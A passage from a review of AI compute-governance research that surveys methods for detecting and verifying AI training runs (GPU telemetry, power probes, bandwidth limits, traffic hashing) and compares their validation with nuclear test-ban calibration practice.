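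Some proposals require finer distinctions than the one between training and inference. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that delaying training runs is not enough, because developers would keep improving their methods and could advance suddenly once training resumed. Lifland wants companies to report how they divide their computing power between AI research, safety research and serving customers, with outside auditors checking the reports. The auditors would have to confirm that the chips they can see are doing what the company says and that there are no other chips. The classifiers that researchers tested in 2026 separate training from inference, which is much easier than separating safety research from other research.

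### Classifying work from a chip's own sensors

The broadest test of workload classification so far used sensors already built into Nvidia's chips. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine measurements every second throughout each run, including power draw, temperature, memory use and clock speed. None of these measurements reveals the model or its data, which makes the method easier for companies to accept.

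Training should use roughly three times as much energy as inference for the same amount of text. Both involve running the text through the model, but in training the chip must also work backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much computation as the first step.

Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, from a laptop processor to Nvidia's B200 for data centres. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees. It classified 98.2 per cent of the runs correctly, missing 1.1 per cent of the training runs and raising false alarms for 3.1 per cent of the others.

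The classifier also worked on unfamiliar chips if it was trained on enough others. When Rahman and Tajdari trained it on eight types of chip and tested it on the ninth, it was right more than 99 per cent of the time, though its training data generally included the same kinds of work on the other eight. When it was trained on only one consumer chip, its accuracy on data-centre chips often fell below 50 per cent. Seismologists had a similar problem with neural networks trained on data from too few regions.

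All these figures hold only if the readings are genuine. The operator's software normally reports the readings, so inspectors would need tamper-resistant hardware to guarantee that nobody had altered or replaced them.

### Measuring power from outside

Inspectors can avoid that problem by using their own instruments. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and measured the current ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 publicly available language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

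Two features of the collection probably make this result better than inspectors could expect in practice. More than half of the recordings, 510 of the 930, were of training, whereas training would be rare at a site that is supposed to do only inference. Gargiulo and Kulp also made sure that every training recording included at least one complete update of the model's parameters, the most recognisable part of training.

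When researchers disguised the training, the classifiers in both studies still caught most of it, but detection fell to between 43 and 88 per cent for the hardest disguises that the classifiers had not seen before.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) built a detector from recordings of permitted work rather than examples of training. The recordings show the current drawn by an H200 GPU while it read prompts, generated text or idled. The detector scores each five-second stretch of current by how unusual it is compared with these recordings. Kimpson set the threshold so that 5 per cent of a separate set of permitted recordings would exceed it. To prevent single odd readings from triggering an alarm, the monitor raises one only when three of five consecutive stretches exceed the threshold.

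Kimpson then inserted 192 episodes of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, into a day of ordinary inference. The recording cut four episodes short, but the monitor detected all of the other 188, usually within about three seconds. By the calculation used earlier for North Korea's tests, detecting all of 188 independent trials puts the miss rate below about 1.6 per cent, compared with a bound of 39 per cent for six trials. AI researchers can get such a tight bound in a day because training is not yet banned.

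But Kimpson tested only one small model on one chip and inserted the training the same way every time, so the bound is weak evidence of how the detector would perform on other chips and models. Kimpson also did not test an operator who adapts to the detector.

The false-alarm rate is less certain. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but the chip was idle for nearly all of that time. It raised none during the roughly 28 minutes of actual inference, but that is too short a period to rule out a true rate of about six an hour.

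The most useful finding for validation is that mistakes in the recordings of permitted work can break the monitor without inspectors noticing. Some mistakes are obvious. In one trial Kimpson left out two kinds of permitted work, including idling, and the monitor then stayed in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the time the chip was idle, which inspectors would notice at once. But with a different gap in the recordings, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms, so it looked exactly like one that was working well. Only a test with known training exposed the fault. The broken monitor flagged 0.17 per cent of that training, while the working one flagged all of it. Inspectors therefore need to keep testing such a monitor with real training, even though it can be built without any.

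An alarm from Kimpson's monitor means only that the chip is doing something undeclared. Undeclared non-AI work also kept the monitor in alarm almost continuously. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which prompts an investigation but does not establish a violation. The recordings of permitted work resemble the templates used in some schemes for verifying nuclear warheads, where the hard part is proving that the template is authentic.

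Kimpson also used these new recordings to test two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp. One mislabelled 2.4 per cent of the prompt-reading as training, and the other, which had learned from a wider range of examples, mislabelled all of it. Both had performed well on their original data, and an inspector could not have known from that data which one to trust.

### One meter for a whole data centre

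Fitting a probe to every chip would be expensive and intrusive. A single meter where the electricity enters the building would be simpler, but it would measure only the total power. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) look for a regular cycle in that total. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together at high power, then exchange results at lower power, repeating about once a second. Inference has no such shared cycle because requests arrive at random.

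The rhythm drifts as chips heat up or slow down, so a search for one fixed frequency soon loses it. The team borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that finds the most likely path of a changing frequency. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the tracker detected at least 96 per cent of runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent for each five-minute observation. At that rate, one meter would produce about three false alarms a day. The researchers could set a much lower rate by combining observations over a longer period.

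All of this was simulated. The team adapted a published model of the power that training draws, but found no equivalent for inference, so it built its own and chose how strongly the power would fluctuate. The false-alarm rate depends directly on that choice. Staged on-site inspections have the same weakness when the organisers and the inspectors rely on the same models of how gas moves through rock. The meter also detects a regular cycle rather than training itself, so other machinery with a similar cycle could set it off.

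### How much computation a power meter can rule out

Recognising training is not enough to enforce a limit on its size. Every operation uses energy, so a power meter might also show how many operations the chips have carried out. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, describe the relation as

*P* = *r* × *F* + *P*₀,

where *P* is the power, *F* the number of operations per second, *r* the energy that each operation uses, and *P*₀ the power that goes to everything else, such as cooling. The meter shows only *P*. Since *r* depends on the type of calculation and the chip's settings, a few expensive operations can draw as much power as many cheap ones. Seismologists face the same ambiguity when a small, well-coupled explosion looks like a larger one.

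The team expressed the uncertainty as

*β* = *C*hidden / *C*max,

where *C*hidden is the largest amount of undeclared computation that the reading cannot rule out, and *C*max is the most the machine could do in the same time using the declared number format. From measurements on Nvidia A100 chips, they calculated a worst case of *β* = 1.16. A power reading alone therefore could not exclude hidden work equal to the machine's whole declared capacity. (The figure can exceed 1 because chips perform some kinds of arithmetic faster than others.) If inspectors could also re-run the declared work under known conditions, along with other restrictions on the operator, *β* fell to 0.059.

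Both figures are upper limits, because the team gave every unknown quantity the value most favourable to a cheat, and possibly no real schedule of work could combine all those values. Overestimating is the safer error for verification, but the biased estimates of Soviet yields show that it can still do harm if officials treat the limit as their best estimate.

### Limiting traffic between chips

A bandwidth limit can prevent large training runs as well as detect them. Developers usually train a large model on many groups of chips, each with its own copy of the model. After each step, the groups must exchange the parameter changes they calculated to keep the copies identical. During inference, each copy can process requests without communicating with the others.

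Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate how much more network traffic training needs than answering questions, using DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, a group of chips would have to send about 1.3 terabytes and receive as much at every training step. With one step every ten seconds, that averages about 270 gigabytes per second. A unit of 72 chips answering questions might produce 720,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, or 1.4 megabytes per second at two bytes per token. Training would need nearly 200,000 times as much traffic.

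A prototype detector built under the supervision of MIRI's Aaron Scher used four A100 chips in two connected machines. The tests included training two small language models and running inference with text, image and video models. Traffic between the machines averaged between 1 and 3 gigabytes per second during ordinary training, and about 10 kilobytes per second during text inference. An alarm threshold of 1 megabyte per second easily separated the two. A published training method that needs far less communication also set off the alarm.

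The margin was much narrower for some lawful work. Image generation peaked at about 700 kilobytes per second, and loading a model onto the chips exceeded the threshold, so a real system would need an exception for loading. The threshold may also not suit larger systems, since the estimate of 1.4 megabytes per second for a 72-chip unit is above the level that worked for four chips.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin give no error rates, and they chose the threshold partly by looking at graphs. The chips in their prototype had slower connections than the chips in modern training clusters. They did not test it on non-AI work, everyday research experiments or the mix of jobs in a working data centre. They also left open whether a bandwidth limit would stop reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by practising tasks. This training is largely inference, so it may need much less communication. The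 operator's own machines report the traffic in the prototype, so it shows only that the method can work with an honest operator.

### Recording traffic and re-running work

If inspectors could check everything that leaves a data centre, an operator would have difficulty getting a secretly trained model out. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a way to do this without letting inspectors read the data:

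- Devices on every cable into or out of the data centre calculate a hash of the traffic. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data, but does not reveal what the data is.
- The inspectors store the hashes, and the operator stores the original data.
- Later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random, and the operator must produce the matching data.
- A separate, secure facility re-runs that work and checks whether the declared model would have produced the recorded output.

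Inspectors would not need to re-run much. If a share *p* of the records is false and inspectors check *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

Making 3,200 checks would give a 96 per cent chance of catching an operator who falsified one record in a thousand, however much traffic the data centre handled. The same chance of catching an operator who falsified one record in ten thousand would require about 32,000 checks.

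The formula assumes that re-running a record always shows whether it is false. But a model can give slightly different output when it processes the same input again, so the check has to tolerate small differences, and a dishonest operator could try to hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues leave that problem to other research. Their system would stop the results of secret work from leaving the cluster through the monitored cables, but it would not stop the work itself. It also depends on physical monitoring to make sure there are no other cables.

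Their paper describes a design and reports no test results. They think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. The hardware firm Amodo says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is working on a pilot of the later steps, with recomputation and network recording on one rack of H200 chips. The article gives no results and does not say how many chips the rack holds.

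### How far the tests are from full scale

Cankaya and colleagues designed their system for data centres with around 100,000 AI chips or more, a size they describe as realistic for a full-scale site. The published hardware tests were far smaller.

| Test | Most chips working together | Largest model trained (parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 8 | 70 billion |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 4 | 8 billion |
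| Gargiulo and Kulp | 1 | 21 billion |
| Kimpson | 1 | 0.168 billion |

Going from 8 chips to 100,000 is a 12,500-fold extrapolation. Seismologists are already cautious about applying the results of the American explosions in granite to a suspected 500-ton test, which would be a 100-fold extrapolation.

The training runs were also far too short to break any proposed rule. Rahman and Tajdari's 1,404 runs took about 117 hours of chip time in total. An H100 would need about 2,800 hours to reach 10²² FLOP, where the draft agreement's restrictions begin. The tests therefore concern the type of work a chip is doing, and provide hardly any evidence about whether detectors can measure the size of a large run.

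Small error rates also become large numbers at full scale. If 100,000 chips were all doing permitted work, a false-alarm rate of 3.1 per cent would mean about 3,100 wrongly flagged at any moment. At the rate of Kimpson's single false alarm in 8.8 hours, the same chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. A value of 0.059 for *β* corresponds to 5.9 per cent of capacity, which for 100,000 A100s at their top speed for 16-bit arithmetic would add up to 10²⁴ operations in about six days.

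Because a prohibited run would occupy thousands of chips at once, inspectors could look for many simultaneous alarms and ignore isolated ones. Rahman and Tajdari also argue that training spread over several chips is easier to recognise, because the chips have to exchange data in characteristic patterns. Looking for simultaneous alarms would help less if false alarms tended to occur together. For example, a software update that made permitted work look unusual could set off thousands of alarms at once, much as irregular rock can cause errors at a whole group of neighbouring seismic stations. Tests on one to eight chips cannot show how often this would happen.

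### Who runs the tests

In most of these studies, the people who built the detector also chose the work it had to recognise and any disguises. Rahman and Tajdari went furthest in testing their own work, alternately improving the disguises and the classifier over five rounds. But researchers who develop both may overlook the same things in each. Rahman and Tajdari have published their code, and Gargiulo, Kulp and Kimpson have released their recordings, so outsiders can look for weaknesses that the developers missed.

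A testbed run by Lucid Computing, a startup, separates the two roles. According to Amodo, Lucid has fitted instruments to racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster, and a government-funded red team has technical authority over the test plan. The red team publishes its results, including failures. Its authority over the plan is a stronger safeguard than the external scenario group for the Namibia exercise, because the people trying to defeat the system also decide how to test it. The article reports no findings so far and no chip count.

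Governments could not yet rely on any of these tools to enforce a ban. In the overview *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres, with inspectors and satellites checking that they stayed off. Working detectors would allow data centres to restart for permitted work.

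## Which calibration practices carry over to AI

Test-ban specialists have relied on six practices: calibrating particular sites, setting off surrogate explosions, keeping archives, running joint experiments with a rival, holding blind tests, and sharing data early. Each practice depended on some condition, and AI inspectors can copy it only where that condition, or something close to it, holds for data centres.

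The verdicts in the last column come from comparing each nuclear condition with what AI inspectors would face. The AI proposals often cite nuclear precedents, but they do not give these verdicts.

| Practice | What made it work for nuclear monitoring | Closest public AI equivalent | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site calibration | Known source, unchanging rock | Recording permitted work at a known data centre | Yes, if inspectors witness and repeat it |
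| Surrogates | Similar waves, confirmed by nuclear recordings from the same site | Training runs on one to eight chips | Plausibly for single chips, not yet for whole data centres |
| Archives | Rivals could record each other's tests from abroad | Companies' private records and small public datasets | Only in part, because outsiders have no recordings |
| Joint experiments | Both countries could still test legally | Calls for joint research, and one small privacy trial | Yes, but only while large runs are legal |
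| Blind tests and exercises | Organisers could legally make realistic samples | A testbed with an independent red team | Yes for small runs, less for large ones |
| Open data and early work | Governments shared recordings and built trial networks before the treaty | Published recordings, code and classifiers | Yes, and researchers have begun |

### Recording normal work at a known data centre

A calibration shot shows how the rock between an explosion and a station alters the signal. The closest AI idea is to learn what is normal at one particular data centre. With temporary access to sample its workloads, MIRI suggests, inspectors could find out which patterns of power draw and network traffic go with harmless use. Scher and Thiergart describe the steps:

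- The operator runs its most common permitted work, such as inference on its popular models, while an inspector reads the code to confirm what is running.
- The inspector records power draw, network activity and other outside measurements, and uses them to build a classifier for that site.
- From then on the inspector needs only the measurements. If they drift far from the baseline, or the operator's usual work changes, the inspector looks at the code again.

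The argument for local recordings is much the same as in seismology. A classifier built elsewhere may be less accurate when the software, models and perhaps chips are different, just as a standard Earth model may be less accurate when the rock is unfamiliar.

Calibration shots had two advantages that calibration at a data centre lacks. One was reliable ground truth. The Israeli team at the Dead Sea fired its own charges, timed them to milliseconds and had no reason to mislead anyone. At a data centre, the party under suspicion supplies the known event. Scher and Thiergart concede that inspectors may find it hard to confirm that the code they are reading is the code that is running. Kimpson tested what could happen if an operator secretly trained a model during the baseline recording. A small amount of training was enough to stop the monitor from detecting one kind of hidden training later.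 The monitor also raised no extra alarms on permitted work, so inspectors would not have had that warning. Kimpson concludes that inspectors must witness the recording under conditions in which the operator cannot train.

The other advantage of seismic calibration was stability, since rock stays in place. Kimpson's baseline, recorded over several days, held up well for text generation. The detector flagged only 5 of 850 five-second stretches across five days. But in a rougher check, with baselines taken from about four minutes of a single day, it flagged 11 per cent of the rest of the same recording and 29 per cent of the same kind of work on other days. Even on an idle chip, it flagged 0.1 per cent of the time on one day and 9 per cent on the next.

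AI inspectors would have to repeat their recordings because a data centre, like the atmosphere and unlike rock, changes over time. The Israeli infrasound team had to repeat its explosions in summer and winter because the winds had changed. Inspectors would also need a recording of every kind of permitted work. When Kimpson left prompt-reading out of the baseline, the detector flagged all of it. An operator that serves many models would have much more to declare, and Kimpson did not test how quickly the recording effort would grow.

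Each new recording exposes the code to inspection again, and Scher and Thiergart think governments may one day guard that code as closely as the locations of nuclear weapons. They suggest using a neutral party, or inspectors who live on site and have little contact with home. According to Kimpson's summary, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that inspectors instead record the permitted work on their own hardware. That would be less intrusive, but the baseline would have to transfer to the operator's chips, and the main reason for calibrating on site is to avoid such transfers.

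Site calibration carries over to AI as a procedure that inspectors must repeat rather than do once. It can show them what permitted work looks like, but they still need examples of training to measure how often the monitor misses it.

### Small runs in place of large ones

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would still permit training runs of up to 10²⁴ FLOP with approval, and these are the obvious surrogates for a banned run of, say, 10²⁶ FLOP.

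The 1993 experiment in Nevada covered about the same difference in scale as that between AI training runs of 10²² and 10²⁶ FLOP, but the evidence for extrapolating is very different in the two cases. In Nevada, the team first fired 136 kg of explosive and later about 1.29 million kg in the same place, roughly 9,500 times as much. The larger training run uses 10,000 times as much compute as the smaller one.

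The Nevada team fired and recorded both charges, so it did not have to extrapolate. Researchers then compared the large one with nuclear tests of similar energy a few hundred metres away. AI researchers have published nothing comparable, and their hardware tests used far less than even 10²² FLOP.

Physics also limits how much a larger explosion can differ from a smaller one. A charge 9,500 times as heavy as another of the same shape and density is only about 21 times as wide, and the same rock carries the waves from both. Seismologists can therefore write laws for how a signal should change with yield, test them and find their errors, as Walter's team did when existing models failed to predict the mix of frequencies from the later Nevada shots.

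No similar law fixes what a larger training run looks like, because its designers choose how to use the extra computation. If each chip kept up the same pace, a developer could scale up from 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP in very different ways:

| Size of run | H100 chips | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 16 | 1 week |
| 10²⁶ FLOP, same chips for longer | 16 | About 190 years |
| 10²⁶ FLOP, many more chips | 160,000 | 1 week |
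| 10²⁶ FLOP, some of each | 16,000 | 10 weeks |

Nobody would choose the setup in the second row, but it shows that a run's total FLOP is a poor predictor of what a sensor would record. A probe on one chip might record nearly the same pattern in every row, while a meter on the whole building would record something new in the last two, where thousands of chips have to synchronize their work.

Large clusters also have problems that a laboratory test on a few chips might never produce. Kimpson and colleagues note that no training step can finish until the slowest chip does, and that overheating or congested links can cut a run's speed by tens of per cent for tens of seconds to hours. These slowdowns change the rhythm that their proposed power meter is meant to detect.

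Small runs are therefore reasonable surrogates for large ones when testing a detector that monitors individual chips, especially since Rahman and Tajdari's classifier worked on chip types that were not in its training data. They are poor evidence of how well a detector would work across a whole data centre, and even worse evidence of how well it would measure a run's size.

The resemblance could also weaken as training methods change. Scher and Thiergart warn that classifying work from outside measurements depends heavily on how developers currently train language models. They expect re-running declared work to remain useful after such a change, because inspectors would check the computation itself.

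Researchers can validate a surrogate only by comparing it with the event it stands in for. In 1993, they already had recordings of nuclear tests to use for that comparison. Large AI training runs are still legal and frequent, but outsiders have hardly any recordings of them.

### Who holds the records of past runs

The nuclear archive exists largely because a state could not stop others from recording its underground tests. The Soviet station at Borovoye recorded American explosions from 10,000 km away without anyone's permission. A large training run sends no such signal abroad. The traffic that would identify it stays on the internal network, as *How to Catch a GPU* explains, so developers and the companies that operate their data centres presumably hold the useful records of past runs.

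The effect on research is already visible. Kimpson and colleagues had no real measurements, so they had to simulate their data centre, and they scaled its power to that of a single accelerator board. Real measurements probably exist, because the team reports that data-centre and grid operators treat the power swings from training as an engineering problem to control.

Scher and Thiergart propose that operators keep a registry of how they use their chips. For each training run, it would hold a transcript with successive versions of the model, the data, the settings and the random seed, so that someone could repeat the run exactly. They think operators could start within a year. Because the contents would be so sensitive, the registry might have to stay encrypted except inside a data centre that both sides trust. It would also serve a different purpose from the nuclear archive, since a transcript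 describes a computation and does not record what a power meter or network sensor measured at the time.

Even a run's size can be uncertain. Chips often repeat operations during training to save memory, so a developer might report 10²⁵ FLOP when the chips carried out 1.5 × 10²⁵. An inspector who calibrated a power meter against the reported figure would overestimate how much energy each operation uses. At the same ratio, a run reported at 0.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP would have taken 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations on the chips, so it would break a limit of 10²⁴ only if the limit included repeated operations. American analysts had a similar problem with Soviet tests near 150 kilotons until they obtained true yields from the Soviet side.

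The MIT Datacenter Challenge offers an open dataset of labelled computing jobs with readings from the chips. *Advancing AI Challenges for the United States Department of the Air Force* (2025) describes it as one of the most detailed of its kind. The challenge's organisers wanted to encourage research on AI infrastructure, not on catching violators. Kimpson's public recordings total 23.4 hours, all from one chip.

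Other researchers want publicly funded computing clusters to publish labelled readings from their own training runs in a shared archive. Leading companies have runs of the right size but probably won't release the labels, while independent researchers can label their runs but can't afford large ones. Public projects that build open models may be able to provide labelled readings from large runs. Switzerland's Alps cluster, for example, has more than 10,000 Nvidia chips, over a thousand times as many as were used together in the largest published detector test. Swiss researchers used it to develop Apertus, a model whose parameters and training data are public.

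Supporters of a shared archive acknowledge several weaknesses. The chips' own software reports the readings, so an operator could forge them. The operators who volunteer are likely to be those nobody suspects. A company might also cite its participation as a reason to refuse stricter checks.

These objections matter less for calibration than they would for enforcement. Seismologists also learned from willing hosts, and a baseline needs recordings from honest operators. But relying on willing hosts left gaps in the nuclear data too, and a shared archive would be least informative about operators who use unusual hardware and do not want to contribute. The archive would also need constant additions, because recordings from today's chips will not represent those of 2030.

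### Calls for a joint experiment

People who work on AI verification often cite the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 as a precedent. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) describes it as cooperation that helped advance arms control despite intense rivalry. Amodo cites it alongside Project Vela, an American research programme on detecting nuclear explosions, and calls for the same ambition in AI.

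Most of these writers are asking for joint research, which is a looser idea than the 1988 experiment, when each country measured a particular explosion on the other's territory. Bucknall and colleagues consider four dangers of working with a rival on AI safety:

- The work could advance dangerous AI capabilities in general.
- It could help the rival catch up.
- It could expose secrets.
- It could give someone an opening for sabotage, such as a hidden flaw in jointly built equipment.

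Research on verification and shared protocols may be particularly suitable for cooperation between rival states. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Both countries gained from fewer accidents, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. A power probe or a network recorder might be shareable for the same reason, though the data it collects could be much more sensitive than the device.

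The most recent contribution is *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published on 24 November 2026 by a group of Chinese and Western researchers (Shih, Song and colleagues). They draw lessons from past cooperation and consider how the two countries could turn broad aims into specific claims that each can check. They discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and what it would take to develop verification tools that both sides trust. They conclude that the methods differ in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries accept will take more research and testing, as well as discussions with officials and industry.

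In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, similarly urges scientists in China and the United States to work together, and with colleagues in Europe, Singapore and elsewhere, on checks that don't expose a model's parameters or a company's trade secrets.

*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) proposes an "expert verification exchange" to get nuclear and AI specialists to talk to each other more. Panda and McKeon, who have both worked on nuclear weapons issues, argue that domestic and international politics have obstructed nuclear verification more than technology has, and they expect the same for AI. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) gives an example from early 1963, when Washington wanted seven on-site inspections a year for a complete test ban and Khrushchev offered three. Neither number came from a technical expert. Inspections offered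 reassurance about tremors that seismologists could not identify, but they also offered opportunities for spying.

A small trial has already dealt with one part of that problem. Lawfare describes a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic. The participants could all inspect a piece of code before it ran on private data from more than one organisation, and none had to show its data to the others. The trial is a useful precedent for checking a claim without revealing secrets. But it did not involve measuring a training run, and an American company and a British government institute are not rivals in the way that Washington and Moscow were.

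The 1988 experiment depended on both countries still being allowed to test. AI developers can still carry out the training runs that a ban would prohibit, but once a ban took effect, they could do so only under an exception that both governments were willing to use.

It would be a mistake to repeat the US government's refusal to release the yield of the Soviet test. If a joint AI experiment kept the size of the training run secret, the two governments might still learn to work together, but nobody else could judge how accurate the measurements were.

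### Blind tests and red teams

Blind tests of the radionuclide laboratories rely on realistic samples that are legal to make. Small training runs could serve the same purpose for AI. The draft agreement's restrictions begin at 10²² FLOP, which a single H100 would need nearly four months to reach. Planting short episodes of real training among permitted work, as Kimpson did, would therefore remain legal even under a ban.

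AI testers have an advantage over the organisers of the inspection exercise in Namibia, who had to simulate the traces of an explosion. Testers can run real training, even if only for a few seconds on one chip, so inspectors would not have to depend on a theory about what training should look like.

Kimpson's results also show how such a test can mislead. When the part of the baseline that sets the alarm threshold included a little training, the monitor missed all hidden training of one kind but still flagged more than 99 per cent of undisguised training. An inspector who tested it only with undisguised training would have thought it was working. Kimpson recommends that test cases resemble permitted work as closely as the hidden work would. North Korea's nuclear tests were likewise too easy a sample, because they were not concealed.

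A proper blind test also separates the person who knows the answer from the person being tested. Kimpson both planted the training and built the detector. Lucid Computing's testbed comes closer to the nuclear standard because it has an independent red team. A red team also looks for the conditions under which the system breaks, whereas a blind sample shows only that a laboratory has the ordinary competence to measure a planted isotope correctly.

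How much a failed attack proves depends on who attacked. Scher and Thiergart assume that inspectors may face a well-resourced state that can run any code. A small team with a few racks of chips has a much smaller budget and may give up on methods that a government would pursue. Such a team can still find real weaknesses, but if it fails, it has shown only that the system can withstand that much effort.

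There seems to be no public AI counterpart to the large test-ban inspection exercises in Kazakhstan, Jordan and Namibia. Combining different kinds of data was a weakness in the earlier exercises, and AI inspectors could have similar trouble with power readings, network records and the results of re-run work. But AI inspectors have no agreed procedures to rehearse, whereas the nuclear teams were practising procedures and time limits already set by a treaty.

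### Starting before there is a treaty

Open data and early technical work carry over most easily because they depend least on physics. The organisers of the 1993 experiment shared their raw recordings, and AI researchers have already benefited from the same practice. Kimpson could not have shown that two published classifiers disagreed about permitted work if Gargiulo and Kulp had not released them.

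Openness can also help violators. Gargiulo and Kulp offer their recordings partly so that others can develop stronger ways of evading detection. That helps researchers find weaknesses before an agreement depends on the method, but a future violator can read the same results.

Experts began international trials of test-ban monitoring in 1984, twelve years before the treaty opened for signature. Several writers want AI specialists to start just as early. Panda and McKeon recommend preparing the technical work even when a political opening seems unlikely. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, argues that research now can make later agreements more likely by lowering their cost and easing security concerns. One scheme it describes would put special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and add a separate data centre, verified by both sides, for checks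 on private data.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) is the most detailed comparison of nuclear and AI verification. It examines three groups of agreements: non-proliferation agreements, limits on American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and test bans. In each group, the strongest monitoring system in wide use had no known major failure and had grown out of a weaker one. Inspectors of civilian nuclear programmes, for instance, at first visited only research reactors and later covered all of a country's nuclear facilities. The superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones.

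Based on this history, Baker recommends that researchers develop affordable ways to check AI chips without exposing private information. He also recommends that governments set up a limited verification system early, with the legal powers to close its gaps quickly once they have the political will. Baker argues that, with these preparations, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying rules on AI training would be no worse than ones that nuclear negotiators overcame.

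The record of no known failures is limited evidence that verification works, because Baker counts at most a few known attempts at serious violations under these systems. If there were three and inspectors caught all of them, the calculation used earlier for North Korea's tests would still allow a miss rate of up to 63 per cent. The record excludes any violations that remain secret. Baker also expects states to accept less costly verification for AI than they did for nuclear weapons, at least while they see AI as a lower priority.

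The history of gradual improvement is more persuasive, partly because it includes failures. Inspectors in Iraq concentrated on declared facilities while the government came close to building a nuclear weapon. Other governments then strengthened the inspection system considerably. The IMS was little more than half built when it began recording North Korean tests. A partial AI monitoring system could also produce evidence about its errors, if someone knew independently what the monitored chips were doing.

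### A monitoring network modelled on the test ban's

In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari suggest what a permanent system might look like. They used an Uppsala University database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two countries, the parties nearly always inspected each other. In treaties with many members, an international body supplied the inspectors 47 per cent of the time, about ten times the rate for two-party treaties. Such bodies also used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often.

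From this the team proposes a new AI organisation. Its institutional structure would follow the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, especially in how it involves industry, and its monitoring design would draw on lessons from the CTBTO. Its main layer would be a Global AI Monitoring Network that combines data from electricity grids, chip exports and cloud computing services with readings that operators volunteer. Unusual results could lead to on-site inspections. Some inspections would start automatically, because governments have been reluctant to demand them when the suspect has a powerful ally.

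The database shows how governments designed past treaties but not which designs caught violators, so it supports the proposal mainly as something states have found acceptable before. The technical comparison with the IMS is looser. A seismic station in Kazakhstan can record an explosion in China whether or not China cooperates. But most of the data for the AI network would come from companies and governments that could withhold or alter it, and much of it would concern electricity and chip sales rather than training itself.

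If alarms triggered inspections automatically, the false-alarm rate would be especially important. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, which is probably too low because it misses many company-owned and Chinese sites. If the network wrongly flagged each of them once in a hundred months, it would send inspectors to between 3 and 13 innocent sites a month on average. Andersson Sundén and colleagues list the calibration of these automatic triggers as remaining work.

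## Where the analogy with nuclear testing fails

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that explicitly draw lessons from nuclear precedents for governing AI. However, AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that the analogy is conceptually flawed, especially because AI is a general-purpose technology.

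In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) ask why leading figures in AI so often compare it to nuclear weapons. Both work on nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They call AI a very different technology and argue that governing it domestically is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, as was also true of nuclear weapons.

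Panda nevertheless sees verification as one of the areas where nuclear experience is useful. But Panda and McKeon find that AI writers often move freely between two kinds of nuclear verification. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) accounts for nuclear material inside a country to show that a civilian programme isn't being used for weapons. Arms control verification shows one state whether another is keeping an agreement. Proposals to count AI chips resemble the IAEA's work, while proposals to detect training runs resemble test-ban verification. The differences between chips and plutonium therefore don't show that a training-run detector is impossible to validate, which depends on how training differs from a nuclear explosion.

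### Physics fixes one signal and engineers choose the other

Someone planning a nuclear test can choose its yield, depth and surroundings, and can weaken its signal, but any underground explosion disturbs the rock. The signals of a training run come from decisions that engineers are free to change. For example, the regular cycle that a data-centre power meter is used to detect exists only because engineers currently find it efficient to run thousands of chips in step. If they found a better arrangement, the cycle could disappear while the training continued.

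In an essay in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Panda considers a "significant quantity" of computing power much harder to define than one of enriched uranium or plutonium. The IAEA can define the nuclear quantities mostly from physical principles, but for AI, data, training methods and system design also matter a great deal.

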